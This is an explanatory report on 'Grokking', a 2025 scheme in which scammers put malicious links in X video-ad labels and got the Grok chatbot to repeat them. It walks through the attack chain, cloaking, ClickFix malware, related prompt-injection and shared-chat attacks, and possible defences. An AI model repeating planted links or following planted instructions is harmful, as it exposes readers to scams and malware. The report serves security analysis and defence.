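# How scammers used Grok to spread malicious links on X

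## Ads, link labels and the Grok account on X before September 2025

In September 2025 Nati Tal, head of the security research group Guardio Labs, reported that scammers were using Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, to spread malicious links. The scammers paid X to show video ads with a link in the small "From:" line under the video, then asked Grok in a reply where the video came from. Grok answered publicly, repeating the link in clickable form.

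Tal named the technique Grokking, a word that machine-learning researchers already use for an unrelated phenomenon. The technique is a form of malvertising, the use of paid advertising to lead people to scams or malware. Elon Musk controls both X, formerly Twitter, and xAI, the company that develops Grok. The scammers relied on existing features of X: an ad format that includes a link, ad rules that mostly concerned the wording of ads, and a chatbot account that answers in public.

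### Promoted posts and video cards

A promoted post is one that an advertiser pays X to show to more people. X labels it "Promoted", but users can still like, repost and reply to it, as X explains in its *Creative ad specs*. Replies are one of the places where users can call on Grok. Reports on such ads usually give their reach in impressions. An impression is one display of a post on a user's screen, and one person can account for several. Impression counts don't measure how many people clicked a link or were scammed.

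Advertisers can also make a post "promoted-only". According to X's guide for developers of advertising software, such a post is public but does not appear in the account's public timeline. Anyone who checks a suspicious advertiser by scrolling through its profile will therefore miss these ads.

To advertise a website with a video, an advertiser uploads the video, builds a card around it, attaches the card to a post and pays X to promote the post. A card is a block with media on top and a small panel of information underneath. According to X's technical manual, the *Creatives API Reference*, the advertiser must supply a title and a web address for the panel if the ad leads to a website. X's *Make your videos work harder with the Video Website Card* once promoted the format to advertisers as an auto-playing video with a customizable headline, a destination address and a large area to tap.

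### What fills the "From:" label

Sources describe the link label differently. SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) calls it a hidden metadata field. Tal, in a post of 3 September 2025 that ForkLog reproduced, also wrote that the link was hidden, but said it was in the "tiny" field below the video player, where users can see it. Make Tech Easier's consumer guide, *How to Recognize Grokking On X and Avoid Being the Next Victim*, describes the field as normally holding the name of the account that posted the video.

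X's help page about videos does not explain the label, but its advertising documentation largely does. An older manual page for the video website card, which survives in Chinese as Twitter's *视频网站卡片*, lists what the advertiser has to enter: a video, an internal name, a title and the website's address. X's system then returns a record of the finished card, which also includes a display address. The advertiser has no field for entering this address, and X derives it from the website's address. In the worked example, the advertiser enters the full address of Twitter's developer site, and the display address is the bare domain, developer.twitter.com.

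In January 2024, X moved the domain name of a linked site below the preview picture and put "From" in front of it, according to NewscastStudio's *X restores link headlines* (2024). Android Central's *X is resurrecting old-school link previews, but yawnsville style* describes the address as being on a separate line, between the preview and the reply and repost buttons. Together, the manual and these reports indicate that the "From" label on a card leading to a website shows that website's domain. This is an inference, since the manual describes the display address and the reports describe the label, but ads seen in 2025 fit it well.

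Make Tech Easier probably describes a different situation, in which a user reuses somebody else's video in an ordinary post. X then shows the original owner at the bottom of the video, according to Ri-Technos' *How to Repost Videos Without Retweeting on X Twitter Android and iPhone* (2023), though this is a personal blog post and a weak source. If it is right, X uses roughly the same spot for two purposes, and a user could reasonably look there for the name of the video's creator.

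It is fair to call the address "metadata" because of how X stores it, but "hidden" is misleading if it suggests that only a machine could find it. X warns advertisers that a card's details become publicly visible once the post is out. The label was easy to overlook, particularly under an auto-playing video, but X had the address in its records from the moment the advertiser created the card.

### The ad rules in mid-2025

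Press coverage of Grokking describes it as a way around a ban on links. The Hacker News' *Cybercriminals Exploit X's Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* reports that X allows only text, images or videos in promoted ads. BleepingComputer's *Threat actors abuse X's Grok AI to spread malicious links* says that X had restricted the posting of links to reduce malicious advertising. ForkLog describes a narrower rule, under which X blocks an ad if the link is in the main text. Make Tech Easier says that X allows links in ads once it has approved them. The ban cannot be complete, because X sells an ad format that requires a link.

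That summer, X introduced rules about the style of ads. On 26 June 2025, Musk announced that X would ban hashtags from ads the next day, calling them an "esthetic nightmare" (The Week, 2025). About a month later, X published a quality policy for ads. exchange4media's *X tightens advertising policies, limits emoji usage*, from 23 July, described the ban on hashtags and a limit of one emoji per ad, with an exception for ads aimed only at Japan or Korea. *X Releases New Advertising "Quality Policy," Limiting Emoji Use*, on the law firm blog Advertising Law Updates, includes the rule relevant to Grokking, which is that ads should not include URLs in their text. MediaPost's *X Hints At 'Sleeker,' Pricier AI-Driven Ad Formats*, from early August, describes the same restriction.

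X said in an announcement quoted by Social Media Today that the July 2025 policy would make ads blend into the timeline, without "clunky hashtags, over-the-top emojis, or distracting URLs". This reason concerns how ads look and does not support BleepingComputer's description of a measure against malicious advertising. X may have had an older or unpublished filter for that purpose, but the July 2025 policy does not look like one.

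It is also unclear how strictly X applied its policy on URLs in ads. AdExchanger's *X Has Beauty Standards For Ad Creative* (2025), relaying a report in the trade magazine Adweek, describes X as "advising" marketers. Storyboard18's *X to charge advertisers for "ugly" ads in new "aesthetic score" push* presents the policy as a set of recommendations, and Camphouse's *X Offers Lower Rates for "Aesthetic" Ads* presents it as guidelines that X might enforce more strictly later. X tied ad prices to these guidelines through an "aesthetic score" that made good-looking ads cheaper, and according to Digiday it used Grok to judge how ads looked. The lawyer writing for Advertising Law Updates could not tell what would happen to an ad that broke the rules. X seemed to refuse ads with hashtags, while surplus emojis only lowered the score, but the lawyer gave no answer for URLs. X's *Creative ad specs*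 still explain how many characters each link in an ad's text uses.

A copy of X's *Quality policy* saved in April 2026 no longer contains the sentence on URLs or the limit on emojis. X also no longer bans hashtags and only asks advertisers to avoid symbols or spaces in them. The sentence on URLs was in place by the end of July 2025, and X removed it at an unknown date before April 2026. It was very probably in force when Tal published on 3 September, since trade publications were still describing it as new in early August.

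Even then it covered only the text of the ad. The July policy had separate rules for landing pages, the pages that ads link to, and these rules remain in the later copy. A landing page has to be relevant to the ad and comply with X's other policies, and it should not start automatic downloads. X clearly expected ads to link to other pages, and an advertiser who moved a link from the text to a card was following the policy, at least on where the link was placed.

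Tal described the bait in the Grokking ads as mostly "adult" material, and X prohibits the promotion of adult sexual content worldwide. The saved copy of that rule dates from November 2025, but a user's fact-checking note from January 2024, in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), quotes the same wording, so the rule almost certainly applied in between. X's *Malware and software downloads* also bans advertising for malware, and its *Deceptive & Fraudulent Content* bans clickbait whose main purpose is to drive people to a landing page. The saved copies of these two pages date from 2026, so their exact wording in September 2025 is uncertain.

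There was good reason to doubt the enforcement of the adult-content rule well before Grokking. In *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy*, Vekaria, Shafiq and Zannettou (2023) examined about 35,000 Twitter ads, using an automated text classifier and manual checks, and found that nearly 38% broke the rule. The study audited adult advertising specifically, so the figure is not the share for all ads on the platform, but it makes the ads that Tal saw less surprising. Twitter was also unusual among social networks in allowing adult material in ordinary posts while forbidding it in ads, so a reviewer could not simply remove such material wherever it appeared.

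### False labels before Grokking

Scammers were already misusing the "From:" label. *New Finance Scam Discovered Abusing Niche X/Twitter Advertising Loophole* describes an X ad that analysts at the security company Silent Push found on 1 May 2025. The ad promoted the "Apple iToken", a cryptocurrency token that does not exist. Its label read "From CNN.com", but it led to a website that used Apple's branding and a fake testimonial from its chief executive, Tim Cook, and offered 22 cryptocurrency wallets for payment. The analysts saw no payments when they first checked the wallets, which they attributed to having found the site soon after its launch.

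The false label was possible because X builds a card by sending an automated program to the linked page. The program identifies itself the same way each time, so a website's operator can recognise it and send it to a harmless page while sending people to a different one, a technique called cloaking. X then prints the harmless site's name on the card. According to Silent Push, the scammers in the CNN case used a simpler variant. They pointed a shortened link at CNN until X had built the card, then changed the destination, but the label stayed the same.

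Silent Push connected the ad to nearly 90 websites with almost identical lures, going back to 2024, and believed that one group ran them all. The iToken campaign was the first time the analysts saw this group pay for X ads with a false label. A second ad four days later showed only the domain of the link-shortening service.

The loophole dated back to at least March 2024, when the security researcher Will Dormann spotted an ad from a verified account that displayed forbes.com but took most people who clicked to a Telegram account promoting cryptocurrency schemes. Gizmodo put the post at roughly 1.1 million views. BleepingComputer explained, in an article reposted by Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, HKCERT, that X tries to work out where a chain of redirects ends and displays that final domain. Desktop users could hover over a link to see the first address and might notice the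 mismatch, but X's mobile apps had no equivalent. Fourteen months after Dormann's discovery, the iToken scammers could still produce the same kind of false label.

The iToken group needed a respectable name on the card's label to reassure people before they clicked. Scammers who used Grokking needed their own address there, because they wanted Grok to repeat it. Cloaking could still help them get a landing page past a reviewer, but a label that read "From CNN.com" would have been useless to them.

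### How the Grok account answers

When a user tags the Grok account, @grok, in a post or reply, it answers publicly in the same thread. To answer a question about a post, it needs the surrounding conversation as input. Much of what outsiders know about how it uses that input comes from a failure in July 2025.

On 8 July the account began to publish extremist replies, in what is now known as the "MechaHitler" episode. xAI said a few days later that outdated code had made the account susceptible to existing user posts. The account also published the instructions that xAI held responsible, and the software developer Simon Willison reproduced them in a blog post, Willison (2025). One instruction was to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply. Another was to answer like a human and not repeat information from the original post. According to xAI, these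 instructions led Grok to prioritise "adhering to prior posts in the thread" over responding responsibly or refusing.

Two months before Tal's report, xAI had acknowledged that text from strangers in a thread could shape what the Grok account published. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection when the text contains instructions for the AI system, though a bare web address in an ad label is not obviously an instruction. xAI's July explanation covered the text of posts and did not mention cards. Grok's replies are the evidence that it could also draw on the address in a card.

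Meanwhile, X was encouraging people to ask Grok about ads. It planned to extend its "Explain this post" button to ads so that users could more easily "verify claims and learn about the brands behind them", as quoted by Social Media Today. According to Camphouse, the explanations would draw on third-party sources and the advertiser's own website, so a dishonest advertiser would control some of the source material.

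## September 2025: what Guardio Labs reported

Tal described Grokking in a thread on X on 3 September 2025. ForkLog's embedded copy of the opening post shows that date, but Gonzales (2025), in *Cybercriminals 'Grok' Their Way Past X's Defenses to Spread Malware*, dated the post to 4 September and described it as age-restricted. Press coverage began on 4 September with articles in BleepingComputer and SecureWorld and an entry in *Guardio Labs*, The Hacker News' index of its stories about the group. On 5 September, Information Security Buzz published an article and Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, issued a notice titled *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links*.

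Most of this coverage retells the thread. The Hacker News and BleepingComputer also obtained statements from Guardio or from Tal, who had reported the problem to X, so their articles are the most useful after the thread. Neither outlet said it had counted the ads or followed the links itself.

Guardio is an Israeli company that sells security software to consumers. Its browser extension and mobile protection warn people about scam links, fake login pages and malicious downloads, according to SiliconANGLE's *Guardio raises $40M at $1.1B valuation to enhance consumer cybersecurity* (2026). So the company benefits when people worry about links like the ones Tal described. On its blog, Guardio advertises its researchers' appearances in BleepingComputer and The Hacker News alongside a button for installing the extension.

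This commercial interest is a reason to treat Guardio's statements about scale with some care, since outsiders can't easily check them. It casts less doubt on the technique, because Grok's replies were public posts. Other companies had also acted on earlier findings by Tal's team. In November 2024, the ad network Monetag removed more than 200 accounts after the team reported a malware campaign running through it, according to Infostealers' *DeceptionAds*, a repost of Guardio Labs' own report.

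### The ad, the question and the answer

The scammers first paid X to promote a video, which gave them an audience without having to build one. The videos mostly used adult material as bait, and Tal called it "a mystery" how they got through X's review. Viewers of a teasing clip might also wonder where it came from, so the later question to Grok looks natural.

The scammers put the malicious address in the "From:" label below the video, not in the text of the post, and it apparently escaped X's checks there. Tal wrote that there was "no malicious link scanning whatsoever on X", but an outsider can't establish that. Tal could see that harmful addresses got through, but they would also get through if X did scan them and the scammers used cloaking to show its scanner a harmless page. The Hacker News kept the word "apparently" in one version of its article, but the summary in the site's index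 presents the lack of scanning as a fact.

Next, somebody replied to the ad, tagged the Grok account and asked something like "where is this video from?" Who asked is less certain than most of the coverage suggests. BleepingComputer wrote that it was "(likely)" the same people who had placed the ad, but Hackread's *Scammers Exploit Grok AI With Video Ad Scam to Push Malware* attributes the question to "the same attackers", and Gonzales also wrote that the attackers replied to their own ads. Make Tech Easier wrote that ordinary users ask the question because they expect Grok to name the account that made the video.

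Scammers may have put the questions to Grok themselves, from the advertising account or a second one, and some curious viewers may have asked without prompting. Guardio saw the pattern across hundreds of accounts, which is hard to explain by curiosity alone. A list of the accounts that asked, with the time between each ad and the question below it, would probably show who was behind the questions, but nobody has published one.

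Grok then replied in the thread with the address as a clickable link. If the ads used X's website card, tapping the card would already have opened the scammers' page, so Grok's reply gave the scammers a second link at no extra cost. Grok's link appeared in a post from an account that X runs, as the answer to a question viewers might have had themselves.

### What the Grok account's standing was worth

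Much of the coverage calls Grok a "trusted" account, which sometimes means that users believe its posts and sometimes that X's systems favour them.

Users plausibly believed Grok's replies. Someone wary of an unfamiliar domain under a sexual ad might well click it when X's own assistant gives it as the source. Ben Hutchison of the software security company Black Duck made a similar point in Information Security Buzz, citing people's tendency to rely too much on AI assistants. Chad Cragle, Deepwatch's head of security, told the same site that the link gained "extra credibility and reach" from Grok's status. Both were commenting on Tal's findings, and neither presented a test of how users reacted to the replies.

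Less evidence supports the idea that X's systems gave Grok's replies an advantage. BleepingComputer wrote that Grok's status as a system account boosts a link's reach. In December, *Cybercriminals using AI on X to lure users into clicking bad links* (Knowles, 2025) reported that the scammers wanted their links at the very top of a conversation. None of these reports compares the reach of Grok's replies with that of other accounts' replies.

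Tal also claimed that the link was "amplified in SEO and domain reputation" because Grok had repeated it under a post with millions of impressions. SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the practice of getting a page to appear higher in search results. Search engines treat links from other websites as one sign that a page matters. Domain reputation is an address's standing with security filters, which are more likely to block an address with a bad record or none.

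Tal's claim that a mention by Grok improves a domain's search ranking and reputation remains a conjecture, because nobody has published a measurement, such as a domain's position in search results before and after Grok mentioned it. A mention on a large, well-known site could in principle help a new domain in both ways, but search engines discount many links posted on social networks, and a domain that leads to scams tends to acquire a bad record once security companies notice it. BleepingComputer and WeLiveSecurity, the blog of the security company ESET, both repeated Tal's claim as fact.

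### Where the links led

According to The Hacker News, the links led into "sketchy ad networks", which passed visitors on to fake CAPTCHA pages, infostealers (malware that copies passwords, cookies and other data from a device) and other suspicious content. The domains appeared to belong to a single traffic distribution system, a network of redirects that routes each visitor to a particular page.

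Tal's team had explained how such systems work in the report that Infostealers reposted. Scripts from the ad network examine the visitor's browser and device. The system then chooses an ad within milliseconds, based on information about the visitor and on the advertisers' budgets and settings. Legitimate ad networks work in much the same way. A criminal who buys traffic from an ad network can target people with a particular version of Windows and avoid the virtual machines that security researchers use. Two people who clicked the same link in a Grok reply could therefore have reached different pages, and a reviewer at X could have seen nothing wrong.

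This arrangement lets scammers make money without writing malware or running a fake shop. They can use a smartlink, a single ad-network link that sends each visitor to whichever offer pays most. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that affiliates of the ad network LosPollos, the people who spread its smartlinks, typically placed them on hacked websites and earned a small commission each time a visitor fell for an offer. The links sent visitors to VexTrio, a traffic distribution system that divided them among dating services, sweepstakes, misleading phone apps, financial scams and malware downloads. The head of the company that developed LosPollos denies any connection with VexTrio.

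Affiliates do not need a website. Monetag promoted "direct links", its version of the smartlink, and Guardio found them in clickbait posts on Facebook and X in 2024. Grokking looks like the same business with paid promotion and a chatbot added. It would have been profitable as long as the commissions exceeded what the scammers paid X for the ads, but neither amount is public. No one has publicly named the ad network behind the Grok links, and there is no documented connection to LosPollos or Monetag.

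### What happened to visitors

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. Scammers imitate it because people are used to following its instructions without much thought. Two kinds of fake CAPTCHA were common at the time, but the coverage of Grokking does not specify which kind the links led to.

One kind of fake CAPTCHA asks visitors to click "Allow" to show that they are human. The click permits the site to send push notifications, which appear outside the browser window. Krebs on Security reports that VexTrio and its partners used this permission to send people constant false virus alerts and misleading pop-ups. Each notification may lead the visitor to an offer that earns the scammers money, so they can keep profiting from a single click until the visitor withdraws the permission.

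The other kind, known as ClickFix, tricks visitors into installing malware on their own computers. In the 2024 campaign that Tal's team analysed, the page copied a command to the visitor's clipboard, then asked the visitor to press a series of keys to prove they were human. Those keys opened the Windows Run dialog, pasted the command and ran it. The command installed Lumma, an infostealer that targets social media accounts, banking credentials, passwords and personal files, which criminals can use to take over accounts and steal money.

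In August 2025, a month before Tal's thread, Guardio researcher Shaked Chen reported that ClickFix had overtaken fake browser updates as a way of infecting people, partly because victims no longer had to download a file, according to a summary in The Hacker News. The ClickFix version that Tal's team analysed works only on Windows, so a traffic distribution system would have had no reason to show it to people using X on a phone. They probably got notification requests, dating offers or app downloads instead.

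SecureWorld and ThaiCERT add phishing sites to the list of destinations, and WeLiveSecurity adds forms that steal login details. Knowles quotes Tal directly and also calls the links phishing links, but does not quote Tal saying so. Phishing pages would be unsurprising from a network of this kind, but the September articles in The Hacker News and BleepingComputer do not mention them.

The ads sent visitors to the same traffic distribution system, but several groups could have run them, because these systems take traffic from many affiliates. Even specialists struggle to tell the operators apart. Krebs on Security reports that the security company Infoblox linked VexTrio to several other operators by comparing code, lures and internet records, yet called the relationship between these companies "a mystery". Guardio thought the Grok campaign looked "very organized", which could describe one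 gang or a busy affiliate scheme.

### How large the campaign was

Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts using the technique over the previous few days. Each had published hundreds or even thousands of similar posts. The accounts seemed to post "non-stop for several days" until X suspended them for breaking its rules. According to Make Tech Easier, new accounts appeared as X banned old ones.

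Guardio did not give a total number of posts. For illustration, if "hundreds" is read cautiously as 200, then 200 accounts with 200 posts each would make 40,000 posts. With 2,000 posts each, the same accounts would make 400,000, so Guardio's description fits totals that differ by at least a factor of ten.

It is also unclear how many of these posts were ads. Tal described a scheme that starts with a promoted post, but Guardio's figures cover "similar posts" and do not separate paid ones from the rest. An account that publishes hundreds of videos of the same kind might pay to promote only a few.

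The figures for reach are for individual ads. The Hacker News reported that paid promotion brought hundreds of thousands of impressions, and BleepingComputer reported that some ads reached millions. Hackread gives the highest figure, "reportedly" more than 5 million views, without naming a source. Multiplying these figures by the number of posts would overstate the campaign's reach. A million impressions for each of the 40,000 posts in the illustration would total 40 billion, far more than anyone has suggested. The ads with millions of impressions were the most successful, and the typical post may have reached very few people.

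The reported figures count impressions of the ads, not visits to a website, so they don't support Gonzales's claim that the method had "exposed millions of people to malicious websites". Tal told Knowles that "millions of people see them on their feed", which is closer to the evidence but still treats impressions as people. The figures also don't cover views of Grok's replies. People usually see replies only after opening a post, so probably far fewer people saw Grok's link than saw the video.

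The victim rate from Guardio's earlier work can't be used to estimate the number of victims on X. The Hacker News (2024) quoted Tal as saying that the 2024 fake CAPTCHA campaign delivered over a million "ad impressions" a day and caused thousands of daily victims to lose accounts and money. That would be at least one victim for every thousand or so impressions. But those impressions were largely pop-ups and redirects that opened the fake CAPTCHA page itself, while a user of X would reach an equivalent page only after noticing the ad, finding a link and clicking it.

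Neither Guardio nor X has published how many clicks the Grok links received, how many infections followed or how much money people lost. The share of posts that the scammers paid to promote and the total number of replies in which Grok repeated a malicious link are also unknown. Knowles, reporting more than three months after the thread, still had no victim count. X could count the promoted posts and Grok replies from its own records, and the ad networks would have logs of their visitors. Infections would be harder to trace, because a person who loses an account to an infostealer has little reason to connect the loss with a video on X.

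## Autumn 2025: what kind of attack it was and what could stop it

In October 2025, about six weeks after Tal's thread, the security company ESET described Grokking on its blog, WeLiveSecurity, as indirect prompt injection, an established category of attack. It warned that the same trick could in theory work on any AI assistant built into a trusted platform. Lusa's *AI model manipulated to spread malicious links* (2025) relayed both points on 16 October.

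The warning about other platforms is reasonable, since any assistant that uses strangers' material in its answers can pass on a bad link. But most of ESET's examples differ from Grokking because they involve hidden commands, such as white text in an email that makes an email assistant leak messages. The closest example is a customer service bot that searches forum posts for advice and displays a phishing link.

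ESET's figures for the campaign come from Guardio, the only one of the two companies that counted the accounts. ESET's article credits "researchers" with finding hundreds of accounts, which matches what Guardio had told The Hacker News in September, and its screenshots come from Tal's thread. On 22 October, KnowBe4's *Attackers Abuse Grok to Spread Phishing Links* (2025) attributed the same findings to "researchers at ESET", so someone who reads about both companies could easily think that each had counted the accounts.

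### Whether it was indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone without direct access to an AI system plants a prompt in a web page, email or post that the system is likely to retrieve. The paper predicted that attackers would use this method to make assistants recommend scam websites or hand out links to malware. Grokking has a very similar outcome, but in the paper's scenario the assistant recommends the site because the planted text tells it to.

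In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C states this condition explicitly: the system has to treat the attacker's text as an instruction. One example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to ignore its instructions and approve the application.

Grok had followed planted instructions of this kind before. In *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, Willison (2025) relayed a February 2025 experiment in which posts on X paired an instruction with an invented keyword. Grok then answered prompts containing that keyword with a haiku praising an AI product.

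In the reported Grokking cases, the scammers planted only a web address in an ad's label, and Grok gave that address in reply to an ordinary question. Grok repeated the label accurately, but the label shows where an ad leads and doesn't prove where its video was made. Nothing in the ad overrode Grok's instructions or changed the question.

*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, formally distinguishes the user's task, *t_u*, from a different task, *t_adv*, which an attacker uses planted text to make the agent carry out. Grokking has no separate *t_adv*, because the scammers get what they want when Grok tells the person where the video is from.

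Andrew Bolster of Black Duck took a similar view in September. Apostol (2025), in *Grok AI Exploited in Sophisticated Malware Distribution Scheme Dubbed ‘Grokking’*, quotes him as saying that the content was "just using the model as an amplifier" and that such attacks were closer to social engineering, the manipulation of people, than to a traditional security breach. Bolster also placed Grok in the "Lethal Trifecta" of AI systems that can access private data, can communicate externally and are exposed to untrusted content. Grokking did not need private data, because the address was already public.

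The attack was arguably also indirect prompt injection. NIST (2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards agency, explains that AI models take in data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who controls the data can influence the output. The effects it lists include answers containing information chosen by the attacker and links to websites with malware or fake login pages. It also covers poisoning a knowledge base to get a particular answer to particular questions, which does not obviously require a command. The Grokking scammers controlled part of Grok's input and used it to get Grok to post a malicious link.

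But NIST also says that the attacker is a third party, not the model's main user. Whether Grokking meets this condition depends on who asked Grok the question, which is uncertain. The scammers were a third party if a curious viewer asked it. If they asked it themselves, they were Grok's user as well as the source of the bad data, and the potential victims were people reading the thread.

Grokking was therefore not indirect prompt injection under the narrower definition, but NIST's broader definition covers at least some cases. David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, a description that fits Grokking better. In this older security term, the deputy is a program with special privileges, and an attacker with fewer privileges gets it to act on their behalf. Grok could publish a link under the name of X's own assistant, which was a modest privilege but useful to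 scammers.

### Why the choice of term matters

Many defences against prompt injection try to separate instructions from data. Developers train models to prioritise the user's instructions over anything in retrieved text, or use filters that look for suspicious commands. Even if xAI trained Grok to ignore every command in every ad, Grok would still have to read the ad's card to answer a question about the video. The link in the card is not a command, so the training would give Grok no reason to leave it out of its answer. *PIPETTE* requires a robust agent to ignore the planted instruction but keep the harmless data around it, and a link like this could easily pass as harmless data.

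Experiments on other AI agents show that this gap can be large. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) disguised malicious text as trusted data, such as a comment author's name, so that agents carried out the user's task using false information. Against state-of-the-art defences, planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and planted data up to 50% of the time. The comparison with Grokking is loose because the scammers on X did not have to disguise the address as part of the card.

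Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil is in the Context* that developers should choose defences according to the type of injection. They point out that an attack that changes only the content of an answer, leaving the task intact, can pass checks on the agent's actions and on whether it completed its task. Grokking would pass both checks, because posting replies is the Grok account's job and the reply answered the question.

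xAI still needs to protect Grok against planted instructions. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes an attack that made Grok give away users' chats and other personal information. But fixing that weakness would not stop Grok from repeating a scammer's link.

### The proposed fixes

ESET advised users to hover over a chatbot's link to see its destination. Hovering is less useful when the link redirects, and it does not help people who use X on a phone. BleepingComputer listed three changes X could make, without saying who had proposed them: scanning every field of an ad, blocking hidden links, and having Grok check links against blocklists before repeating them.

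Scanning every field of an ad, which Chad Cragle of Deepwatch also recommended, would be the earliest defense. X could reject an ad containing a known scam domain before anyone saw it, so Grok would have no link to repeat. Honest advertisers would face little more than short delays and occasional false alarms.

A scanner would often miss newly registered domains, which have no record of abuse yet, and sites that use cloaking. A single check is also not enough because scammers can change a link's destination later, as the iToken group did, and a traffic distribution system sends different visitors to different pages. X could recheck running ads from devices that look like those of ordinary users, but this would cost more. Checking more fields would add little if X was already scanning them and its scanner had missed the links because of cloaking.

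What blocking "hidden" links would mean is less clear, because the address was visible, though in small print. Chang and colleagues likewise classify metadata as hidden only if it is left out of what the reader sees. X could ban web addresses from the "From:" label, which would remove new and cloaked domains as reliably as known ones. If the label normally held only an account name, as Make Tech Easier describes, the ban would hardly affect honest advertisers.

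On website cards, however, the ban would remove the line that tells people where a card leads before they tap it. If the card kept its link, that link really would be hidden, and Grok might still find it in the card's data. X could ban links from video cards altogether, but it would lose an ad format that honest businesses use to bring people to their websites. Scammers could respond by showing the address in the video or writing it in a reply, then asking Grok about it.

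A blocklist check on Grok's replies would cover more situations, because it would stop Grok from publishing known scam domains whether they came from an ad, an ordinary post or another reply. But if X used the same blocklists for ads and for Grok, a domain new enough to get past the ad check would also get past the check on Grok's replies.

David C advises developers to be wary of blocking known malicious phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. Web addresses are easier to list than phrases, but scammers can keep registering new ones. Because the links share a traffic distribution system, a list could last longer if security companies included the servers behind the redirects as well as the addresses that appear in ads. Grok's filter would then have to follow each link, and cloaking could defeat it again. X would also have to recheck old replies, since a link can stay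 up long after a blocklist includes its domain.

The main harm to honest users would come from mistakes. A small business whose website was wrongly put on a list would disappear from Grok's answers and might not find out why. Someone who asks Grok whether a suspicious address is a scam also needs an answer that identifies the address, though Grok could write it as plain text instead of a working link.

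A blunter option is to have Grok give no clickable links under ads. David C's post supports this with a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when an AI model processes someone's material, its privileges should drop to that person's. X's July 2025 policy prohibited advertisers from putting web addresses in an ad's text, so under that rule Grok should not add one underneath on an advertiser's behalf. X could enforce this with ordinary software that removes links from finished replies. The software would work on new and cloaked domains because it would not need to judge whether a site was safe.

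The ad's own card would still lead to the scam, though, and people could copy an address that Grok gave as plain text. Scammers could also move their question to an unpaid post. The rule would also remove useful links. Someone who asked Grok whether an advertised product was genuine could no longer get a link to a review or an official warning.

X could reduce this drawback by removing only addresses that come from the ad or its replies, and keeping links that Grok finds elsewhere. This narrower rule looks like the best trade-off of these options, because it would take away the benefit scammers got from Grok, while honest advertisers would lose only a second copy of a link already on their card. X would still need to scan the ads themselves, because people can reach the scam without asking Grok.

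### Shared conversations in December 2025

In December, criminals used the credibility of ChatGPT and Grok in a different way. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes an infection the security company investigated on 5 December. A Mac user searched Google for how to clear disk space. Two shared conversations, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok, appeared near the top of the results, each on the assistant's real website. The user opened the ChatGPT conversation and pasted its command into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. The command installed AMOS, an infostealer that targets passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The Grok conversation contained nearly the same instructions.

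Huntress found similar results for several related searches and published its report on 9 December, according to IT Brew's *With shared AI chats malware masquerades as help* (2025). Sources disagree on how the conversations reached the top of the search results. Huntress says the attackers manipulated search rankings. Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* reports that the attackers paid to promote the conversations, and Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) also calls them ads. Huntress also says the two conversations appeared above the organic results, which would fit paid placement.

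Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a related campaign that used paid Google ads and only one chatbot, ChatGPT. The attackers prompted ChatGPT until it produced a fake installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser, then removed the earlier part of the conversation and shared the rest. A line above the chat identified it as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user, but a hurried reader could miss that line.

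The attackers in these campaigns could prepare an assistant's answer in advance and show it to people who were already looking for help, whereas the Grokking scammers had Grok publish a new reply under an ad. Changes to X's ads or to Grok's replies there would not have affected the shared conversations. A simple link filter on those pages might also have failed, because the Terminal command contained the download address in encoded form. Huntress documented an infection, while the public record on Grokking includes none, but the victim had followed the ChatGPT conversation, not the Grok one.

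## How X and xAI responded, September 2025 to December 2026

X sold and reviewed the ads that the scammers used, and xAI developed Grok. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X's holding company effective 28 March 2025, five months before Tal's thread. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. In the filing, SpaceX treats both deals as transactions between companies under common control. Quartz reports that the first deal valued X at $33 billion and the second valued xAI at $250 billion.

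The companies' names have since changed. In July 2026, SpaceX adopted the name "SpaceXAI" for the combined company, which includes xAI and X, according to *SpaceX rebrands as SpaceXAI* (Hutchinson, 2026). Quartz uses "SpaceXAI" only for the artificial intelligence division, formerly xAI. By November, Dent (2026) was using the name "SpaceXSI" in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*.

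In September 2025, one company could have changed both the ad checks and Grok's replies. How its teams divided that work is not public.

### The first reports in September 2025

Tal contacted X about the scheme and told BleepingComputer that there had been "unofficial confirmation" that Grok engineers had received the report. This probably means that a contact at one of the companies told Tal it had arrived. It does not show that the engineers agreed with Tal's account or planned to act on it. It is also unknown whether the report reached the staff who reviewed ads, who were best placed to stop a malicious address before an ad ran.

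BleepingComputer asked X whether it knew about the abuse and planned to act. X had not answered when BleepingComputer published its article, but that was only a day after Tal's thread, so the lack of an answer means little.

Other outlets soon made the companies' response sound more definite. ThaiCERT wrote on 5 September that "fixes are underway". The only source it listed was the BleepingComputer article. The copy of that article on DigitPatrox mentions only fixes that X could make, so ThaiCERT may have mistaken these suggestions for work in progress.

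Three days later, Çıtak (2025) wrote in *Criminals are Grokking their way into your devices* that X had made no official statement but that its engineers had "acknowledged the issue" to security researchers. Çıtak gave no source for the acknowledgement, which goes further than confirming receipt of a report. Çıtak also wrote that Tal advised users to enable features that block hidden links. BleepingComputer had listed blocking hidden links as something X could do, so users may well have had no such setting to enable.

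### Suspended accounts

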